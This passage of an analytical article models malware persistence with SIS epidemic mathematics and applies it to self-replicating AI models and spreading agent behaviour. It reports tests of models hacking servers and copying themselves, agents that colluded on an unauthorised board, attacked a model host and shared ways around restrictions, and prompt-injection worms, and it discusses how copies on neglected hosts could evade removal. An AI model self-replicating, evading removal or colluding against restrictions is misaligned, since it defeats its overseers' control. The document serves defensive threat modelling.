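If all 152,000 infections were removed at the average rate of 0.901 per day, the last one would be expected to end after 14 days. A constant rate with the correct mean removal time gives 136 days, which is still far too short. The mean removal time is therefore not enough to predict when malware will disappear, even when it is enough to calculate R0.

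When removal rates are constant within groups, population size has little effect on the time until the last infection ends. Ten times as many slow infections add only (ln 10)/0.01, or 230 days. With a heavy tail, the effect can be much larger. If 100 current infections have the residual lifetimes of the office example, the median time until the last one ends is 3.9 years. For 1,000 infections it is 39 years, though the machines would almost certainly have been replaced by then.

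### Lingering below the threshold

Malware can also take years to die out when R0 is below 1 but transmission continues. If defenders reduce β from 0.5 to 0.05 per day in the population with fixed slow hosts, R0, the average number of new infections each infection causes among susceptible hosts, falls to 0.55. Once most slow hosts are susceptible again, the growth equation gives a decline of only 0.48% a day, so the number of infections halves every 145 days, compared with 69 days if transmission stops completely. Among a million hosts, the last infection would end after about six years. With a constant removal rate and the same mean removal time, the number of infections would halve every 17 days.

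Ball, Britton and Neal (2014), in *On expected durations of birth-death processes*, prove that the mean duration of an SIS outbreak that begins with a single new infection does not depend on the shape of the removal-time distribution. In a large population below the threshold, this mean is −ln(1 − R0)/R0 times the mean removal time, or about 16 days in this example. Most such outbreaks end almost at once, and a few last for months. An established botnet already has thousands of long infections, so this average cannot be used to estimate how soon it will disappear.

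For constant removal rates, *Extinction times in the subcritical stochastic SIS logistic epidemic* (2018) derives the distribution of extinction times for all infection rates below the threshold, including those only slightly below the removal rate. *Infection Spreading and Stochastic Extinction* (2026) finds that runs of the same SIS model vary strongly near the threshold, so the length of one outbreak is weak evidence about which side of the threshold the infection rate is on.

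### Endemic persistence above the threshold

Above the threshold, new infections replace old ones, so the malware can persist after every current infection has been removed. In a finite population it will still die out eventually, because at some point all infected hosts will happen to be cleaned before they infect others. Until then, it fluctuates around a quasi-stationary state, the stable pattern an epidemic settles into while it survives.

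For freshly drawn durations, Ball and colleagues show that the mean time from this state to extinction is approximately:

E[T] × [1/(1 − q)] × [√(2π)/(R0 − 1)] × e^(AN)/√N, where A = ln R0 − 1 + 1/R0

Here N is the number of hosts and q is the probability that a single introduction dies out. The time until the last infection ends grows exponentially with N. For an R0 of 5.45, A is 0.88, so ten more hosts multiply the time by several thousand. Below the threshold, a tenfold increase in population adds only a fixed number of days.

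The shape of the removal-time distribution affects only the factor 1/(1 − q). This factor is 6.6 in the 90/10 example and 1.2 for a constant rate with the same mean, so uneven removal makes an established infection last about five times as long. This is because single introductions have the same mean duration for every shape, so if fewer of them take off, those that do must last longer. The proof requires the removal times to have a finite variance, though Ball and colleagues think this condition is almost certainly unnecessary.

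If slow hosts are fixed, the exponent changes too. Clancy (2025), in *Quasistationarity and extinction for population processes under asymptotic reversibility conditions*, gives a formula for hosts with different mean infectious periods. With 90% fast and 10% slow hosts, it becomes:

A = 0.9 ln(1 + Λ) + 0.1 ln(1 + 100Λ) − Λ/β

With Λ = 0.076, A is 0.129 instead of 0.88, so adding ten hosts, one of them slow, multiplies the time to extinction by less than four. Clancy's full formula gives a mean of about 28 years for 50 hosts and about 13,000 years for 100. If durations are drawn afresh, the mean for 50 hosts is more than 10¹⁷ years. Both formulas are approximations for large populations, so the figures are rough, but malware that depends on five slow hosts, as in the 50-host case, could plausibly die out by chance within the working life of a network.

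Clancy's method is not fully rigorous, but it has agreed reasonably well with simulations of many models. Here it reproduces the formula in Clancy's *Precise estimates of persistence time for SIS infections in heterogeneous populations* (2018). Other differences between hosts also shorten persistence. Clancy's *Persistence time of SIS infections in heterogeneous populations and networks* (2017) shows that, for a given R0, differences in either infectivity or susceptibility reduce the exponent, and larger differences reduce it further.

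### Telling lingering from endemic persistence

In a large population, defenders cannot realistically wait for endemic malware to die out by chance, but lingering malware will disappear if they keep conditions as they are. The table compares three cases with the same fixed fast and slow hosts. The figures for the first two cases describe the decline after most fast infections left over from the endemic state have ended.

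| | No transmission | Spreading below the threshold (β = 0.05) | Endemic (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 0 | 0.55 | 5.45 |
| New infections per removal | 0 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Infected hosts that caught the malware in the past day | 0% | 3% | 27% |
| Change in the total per day | −1.0% | −0.5% | none on average |
| Effect of ten times as many hosts on the time to extinction | adds 230 days | adds about 480 days | multiplies it enormously |

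Infection dates are the clearest sign that transmission has stopped. Once it stops, the most recent infection gets a day older every day, and newly connected machines stay clean. Defenders can check this with decoys, which are clean machines left deliberately vulnerable. An infected decoy proves that the malware is still spreading, but not that it is above the threshold.

To distinguish the second and third cases, defenders need to compare new infections with removals over a long period. The ratio of 0.91 is close to 1 even though the malware's R0 is 0.55, because slow hosts account for 95% of infections and few of them are cleaned each day. If sensors missed a tenth of removals, the malware would appear endemic.

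The total is informative only if the study is long enough. A decline of 0.5% a day adds up to 3% in a week, which is easy to miss, and 35% in three months. A stable total, such as Mozi's after its kill switch, suggests that new infections are replacing old ones. A falling total does not prove that malware is below the threshold, because the number of hosts it can infect may also be falling, as it was for Conficker when people replaced old versions of Windows.

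A more direct test is to clean a random half of the infected hosts in a part of the network that the rest cannot reinfect, without closing the security hole. Endemic malware will return to roughly its previous level, whereas lingering malware will continue to decline from its reduced level. The test requires enough infected hosts that the malware is unlikely to die out by chance.

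## Applying the calculation to self-copying AI

Nobody has measured removal times for AI replicators in the wild, but AI models can already copy themselves between machines in controlled tests. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, had language models break into deliberately vulnerable servers and install working copies of a model there. In one run, a model spread through three further machines in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each copy starting the next. The researchers then ended the experiment while the last copy was still working, so they learned only that the copies outlasted the test. A longer run would have added little information about removal times, because nobody was trying to remove the copies.

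Those tests used data-centre graphics processors (GPUs). William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of the AI company Anthropic looked at much weaker hardware in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026). They think small models may be months away from copying themselves across household devices such as Android TV boxes. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, completed the whole process in simplified tests.

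Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that these tests left out some security steps. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), critics also object that the controlling model ran elsewhere, so the tests did not show self-replication. The researchers' summary in October 2026 was "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, 2026).

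The closest incidents outside such tests involved agents (AI systems that carry out tasks using software tools) that were already running. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) summarises an investigation of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. In September 2026, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* described about 18,000 posts on a small German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. These agents shared answers and ways around restrictions. In both cases behaviour spread between agents, but there is no sign that models copied themselves to new machines.

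The wiki posts can be sorted by day and agent name, so researchers could measure the time from each agent's first post to its last. But this would mostly show how long the agents' tasks ran, not how long the behaviour would have continued.

### What counts as removal

For a self-copying model, an infection is a running copy that can create further copies. The infection ends when that copy can no longer run. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) uses a similar unit, counting active AI systems instead of machines, so moving or restarting a system does not add to the population.

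| Cause of removal | What it ends | When it is likely to happen |
|---|---|---|
| A budget runs out or a bill goes unpaid | Every copy on the account | On a date set by the provider |
| Credentials expire or someone revokes them | Every copy that depends on them | On a fixed date, or soon after discovery |
| A provider suspends an account | Every copy on the account | After the provider notices misuse |
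| An owner deletes a copy | That copy | When the owner checks the machine |
| An owner retires the hardware | Every copy that needs it | More often as the hardware ages |

If these causes act independently, the chance that a copy survives them all is the product of its chances of surviving each one. Suppose a copy runs on a server rented for 30 days, and the provider has a constant 2% chance per day of finding it. The mean removal time is (1 − e^(−0.6))/0.02, or 22.6 days, and no copy lasts beyond day 30. On a private machine with the same chance of discovery but no rental to expire, the mean is 50 days and some copies last for many months.

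One suspension can also remove many copies at once. If 100 copies share an account that the provider closes after 100 days on average, the last copy survives 100 days on average. If each copy has its own account with the same average closure time, and the closures are independent, the last copy survives about 520 days on average. The mean removal time per copy is the same in both cases, but a model that treats removals as independent overestimates how long the group on the shared account survives.

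Files left on a disk after a copy stops running cause no new copies while inactive, but someone or something might start them again. The removal time should therefore run until a restart is no longer possible, with the spread rate set to zero while the copy is inactive.

For behaviour that spreads between agents, an infection is an agent session that follows the behaviour and can pass it on. The infection ends when the agent corrects itself, the session finishes or an operator resets the agent. Wu and colleagues also count quarantine as removal, which is reasonable for calculating R0, as it was for quarantined malware. They do not assume lasting immunity, so a reset agent can adopt the behaviour again.

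Resetting the agents may not be enough if their messages remain on a shared board or wiki, where later agents can read them. In that case, the messages should have their own removal times, measured until someone deletes them. The wiki's owner deleted some of the agents' posts.

### A constant removal rate in AgentWorm

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, use an SIS model to project how malicious instructions might spread among 40,000 agents on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. In their tests, no infected agent got rid of the instructions by itself, so removal in the model represents occasional cleaning by operators. Every infected agent has the same 5% chance of being cleaned in each cycle of interaction. With k contacts per cycle and a share a of attempts succeeding, the endemic level is:

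i = 1 − γ/β, where β = ln(1 + ka) and γ = −ln(1 − 0.05)

With five contacts per cycle and success rates of 40% to 84%, depending on the language model, the endemic level is 95% to 97%. If operators clean half of all infected agents each cycle, it falls to between 37% and 58%. If the number of contacts also drops to one per cycle, the infection dies out.

A few rarely cleaned agents could reverse that last result. Suppose operators still clean 90% of agents at the 50% rate but the other 10% at only 0.5% per cycle. With one contact per cycle and a 63% success rate, the average across the language models, R0 rises from 0.70 to 10.4. The infection then settles at about 21% of agents.

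Uneven removal could also make the 95% projection too high. A 5% chance of removal per cycle gives a mean infection time of 20 cycles. The mean is also 20 if 90% of agents stay infected for an average of 2 cycles and the other 10% for an average of 182. But fixed differences between hosts lower the endemic level, so it would then be 62% at a success rate of 40% and five contacts per cycle.

To represent long-lived infections, AgentWorm's model would need separate removal rates for closely supervised and neglected agents, and a cycle of known length. Twenty cycles could mean 20 hours or 20 weeks, depending on how often agents interact.

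### Different removal rates for different agents

Wu and colleagues allow different types of agent to have different removal rates. If an agent of type a is affected, the average number of type-b agents it affects is:

K_ba = λ_ab q_ab / γ_a

Here λ_ab is the rate at which a type-a agent passes its state to type-b agents, q_ab is the average chance that a recipient adopts the behaviour, and γ_a is the rate at which type-a agents are removed. R0 is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix K.

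In the earlier 90/10 example, 90% of new infections are on hosts with a removal rate of 1 per day and 10% are on hosts with a rate of 0.01 per day. At a spread rate of 0.5 per day, a fast host causes 0.45 infections on fast hosts and 0.05 on slow ones, while a slow host causes 45 on fast hosts and 5 on slow ones. The matrix of these four numbers has a largest eigenvalue of 5.45, which is the correct R0. Treating the two kinds of host as separate types therefore avoids the error of averaging their removal rates.

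However, the types must reflect how removal happens. Wu and colleagues introduce types to represent different model families, but two sessions of the same model can have very different removal times if an operator watches one and forgets the other. If removal rates change with age within a type, the type's mean removal time can replace 1/γ_a in the calculation of R0.

The contact and removal rates have not yet been measured. Wu and colleagues say that measuring them requires experiments on groups of agents with detailed monitoring. Their tests measured only whether an agent acted harmfully after receiving another agent's unfinished work. The four main systems tested did so in 40% to 95% of scenarios, compared with 0% to 5% on normal tasks. The remaining scenarios do not give a recovery rate, because they include refusals, failed attempts and timeouts.

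### A threshold that depends on the number of copies

Collaboration between agents could make the spread rate depend on how many there are. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, N agents work together on an attempt to add more. With probability p(N) the attempt succeeds and adds κN agents on average. During the same interval, of length τ, a fraction μ of existing agents is lost:

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

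The population grows if p(N) is greater than μ/κ. If p₀ is the success rate of a tested group of N₀ agents, the model assumes:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−g)

The parameter g measures how much larger groups gain from collaboration. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the critical population size:

N_crit = N₀ [(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/g)

In one of Crawley and Tanaka's examples, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, g is 0.035 and μ/κ is 0.20. The population declines below about 463 agents and grows above that number, so a laboratory that tested only 16 agents would miss the danger. The values are illustrative, and Crawley and Tanaka do not claim that real agents are close to such a threshold.

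The result is very sensitive to removal:

| Loss per interval, μ/κ | Critical population size |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 16 |
| 0.20 | 463 |
| 0.30 | about 21,000 |

In a population of steady size, μ is about τ/E[T] if the mean removal time E[T] is much longer than the interval τ. Doubling E[T] would therefore halve μ and reduce the critical size from 463 to 16.

Long-lived copies also make μ depend on the ages of the copies. In the 90/10 example, μ is initially 0.90 per day for 1,000 new copies, but only 0.01 per day for 1,000 copies that have already lasted ten days. The first group could shrink below the critical size while the second grows, so the number of copies alone cannot determine the outcome.

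Crawley and Tanaka assume the loss fraction, μ, is constant, and relate it to spent budgets, expired credentials, revoked permissions and discovery. They suggest letting μ vary with the population size, N, since larger populations may attract more attention. The model would also need to track copies' ages or host types to represent long-lived copies. It assumes the mix of agents stays the same as the population changes, but slow removal on some hosts would gradually change that mix.

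### When long-lived copies spread more slowly

The earlier formula R0 = βE[T] assumes that all hosts spread an infection at the same rate. This is a poor assumption for AI replicators, because a copy's speed depends on its hardware. If β varies between hosts, R0 is the average of each host's spread rate multiplied by its removal time:

R0 = E[βT] = E[β]E[T] + Cov(β, T)

The covariance is positive if longer-lived copies tend to spread faster and negative if they tend to spread more slowly.

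In the 90/10 example, suppose fast hosts still spread the infection at 0.5 per day but slow hosts spread it at only 0.05. Fast hosts contribute 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.45 to R0, and slow hosts contribute 0.1 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.50. R0 is therefore 0.95, down from 5.45.

The average spread rate is 0.455 per day and the mean removal time is still 10.9 days. Multiplying them gives 4.96, which is far too high because the covariance between spread rate and removal time is −4.01. A modeller who multiplied the two averages would wrongly predict that the replicator could sustain itself, even if both averages were measured correctly.

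| Spread rate of slow hosts per day | E[β]E[T] | Cov(β, T) | R0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.96 | −4.01 | 0.95 |
| 0.5, the same as fast hosts | 5.45 | 0 | 5.45 |
| 1.0 | 6.00 | 4.46 | 10.45 |

R0 reaches 1 if slow hosts spread the infection at 0.055 per day, or 11% of the fast hosts' rate. It is therefore more useful to know how well a model runs on long-lived hosts than on an average host.

With an R0 of 0.95, the replicator could still linger for years, like other malware below the threshold. A new copy on a fast host would lead to 11 copies, including itself, and a new copy on a slow host would lead to 101. Once slow hosts dominate, the number of copies would fall by only 0.09% per day, halving about every two years.

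The spread rate may also change during a copy's life. If every host starts with a spread rate of 0.5 per day but stops spreading after ten days, R0 in the 90/10 example is 0.93. A forgotten copy that has stopped spreading, for instance because it has lost internet access or has no more machines to reach, can therefore remain for months without adding further to R0. On a network, limited contacts have a similar effect.

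### Could AI copies last for a long time?

Some malware infections last for months on machines nobody maintains, and AI copies might do the same. A copy on a private machine has no cloud bill and no provider to suspend it. Revoking access to a company's model would not stop it either if it carries its own model weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), as in the tests by Air and colleagues. Zhou and Freeman note that a replicator on household devices would have no central point to shut off.

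Selection would favour copies on neglected machines even if they landed there at random, so this outcome could arise without anyone intending it. A capable model could also choose its hosts. In the example where slow hosts spread the infection at a tenth of the normal rate, raising their share of new copies from 10% to just over 11% brings R0 above 1.

Removal time also depends on who controls the host. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems run by one organisation, systems shared under common rules, and open environments with no central authority. An organisation can reset all its own agents, but in an open environment it may have no power over anyone else's, so removal is likely to be slower and more uneven.

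The main argument against long-lived copies having much effect is that their hardware is weak. Saxton reports that Anthropic's researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 TV boxes and got only 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. At that speed, generating a million tokens would take about a month. Saxton tried a model with one billion parameters on the small computer that controls some household lights. When told to operate only three listed devices, the model also tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist. This mistake suggests that a model small enough for the weakest machines may be too unreliable to spread, though this was a single informal test of a different task.

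Splitting one model across several devices also makes the copy more fragile. If the copy needs all 15 of its devices, and each fails independently at a constant rate after an average of 100 days, the first failure comes after an average of 6.7 days. The copy then stops unless it can replace the missing device.

Zhou and Freeman expect a household replicator to be slow, with a doubling time of days. If copies doubled every five days without removal, each would create (ln 2)/5 = 0.14 new copies per day and would have to last an average of 7.2 days for the population to sustain itself. The 15-box copies last an average of 6.7 days, so they would fall just short of this, with an R0 of 0.92.

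The hardware limit may weaken, however. Zhou and Freeman ran a nine-billion-parameter model on eight of nine types of hardware. They also estimated that by the end of 2026, small models would be able to replicate as well as GLM-5.2 if they kept improving at their past rate. A better small model could raise the spread rate on neglected devices without changing how long those devices stay infected.

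Heavy use may also attract attention, because a running model can slow down its host, increase its electricity use and create unusual network traffic. Suppose that each time a copy tries to create another, it succeeds with probability s and is removed as a result with probability d. A copy can make at most 1/d attempts on average, so R0 cannot exceed s/d, however long the copy would otherwise last. If 10% of attempts succeed and 15% lead to removal, R0 is at most 0.67. If only 5% lead to removal, the limit is 2.

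RepliBench, a 2025 set of self-replication tests by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, treated staying on computers for long periods as a separate skill. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that the earlier models it tested also struggled with this. Those results are now old, and the tests by Air and colleagues show that copying has improved greatly since then. But the newer tests do not show whether copies can survive attempts to remove them.

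For household devices, the evidence suggests a negative covariance between removal time and spread rate, because the machines that people neglect are often too weak to run a capable model well. Neglected private servers with powerful GPUs are a more serious concern because they could combine long removal times with fast spread, but nobody has measured how many such servers a replicator could reach or how long it would last on them.

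### Finding the unknown that decides the result

A useful calculation starts with a list of host types, separated by who can remove a copy and how much computing power it has. For each type, a modeller needs the share of new copies that land there, w, the mean removal time, m, and the average number of new copies per day, β. If new copies are divided among the types in the same way whatever host they come from, then:

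R0 = Σ wβm

The matrix used by Wu and colleagues is more suitable when some devices can reach only certain types of device, for example when household devices can reach only other household devices.

The values below are assumptions chosen to demonstrate the method, not estimates from data. The ranges are in brackets.

| Host type | Share of new copies | Mean removal time in days | New copies per day | Middle contribution to R0 |
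|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented cloud servers | 60% | 4 (2–8) | 0.1 (0.05–0.2) | 0.24 |
| Monitored company servers | 25% | 6 (3–12) | 0.1 (0.05–0.2) | 0.15 |
| Neglected private servers | 5% | 100 (20–500) | 0.05 (0.01–0.25) | 0.25 |
| Household devices | 10% | 20 (5–80) | 0.005 (0.001–0.025) | 0.01 |

The middle values give an R0 of 0.65. R0 is 0.11 if every removal time and spread rate is at the low end, and 8.0 if they are all at the high end. The ranges therefore include both rapid extinction and sustained spread, which a single estimate of 0.65 would not show.

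The next step is to change one unknown at a time and keep the others at their middle values:

| Unknown | R0 at the low end | R0 at the high end |
|---|---|---|
| Removal time or spread rate on rented cloud servers | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Removal time or spread rate on company servers | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Removal time or spread rate on neglected servers | 0.45 | 1.65 |
| Spread rate on household devices | 0.64 | 0.69 |
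| Share of copies on neglected servers, from 1% to 20% | 0.47 | 1.34 |

Only the uncertain values for neglected servers can bring R0 above 1 on their own. The other host types contribute 0.40, so with 5% of new copies on neglected servers, each of those copies would have to create an average of 12 others for R0 to reach 1. The middle values give five, and the full range runs from 0.2 to 125. In this example, a modeller should report that whether R0 exceeds 1 depends on whether the true average is above 12.

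That number should come from measuring spread and removal on the same hosts, because the two can also be related within a type. Suppose half of the neglected servers keep a copy for 190 days and create 0.01 copies per day, while the other half keep it for 10 days and create 0.09 per day. The averages are again 100 days and 0.05 copies per day. Multiplying them gives five new copies per server, but the correct average is 1.4.

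Researchers could measure spread rates on isolated machines with similar hardware. Removal times are harder to measure, because a test in which nobody looks for the copies gives little evidence of how quickly real owners would remove them. Records of other unauthorised programs that use a lot of computing power, such as cryptocurrency miners, might provide a first estimate if researchers followed each host and accounted for infections that outlasted the study. An AI replicator could be easier or harder to notice than a miner, so the range of estimated removal times should remain wide until there are data on replicators.
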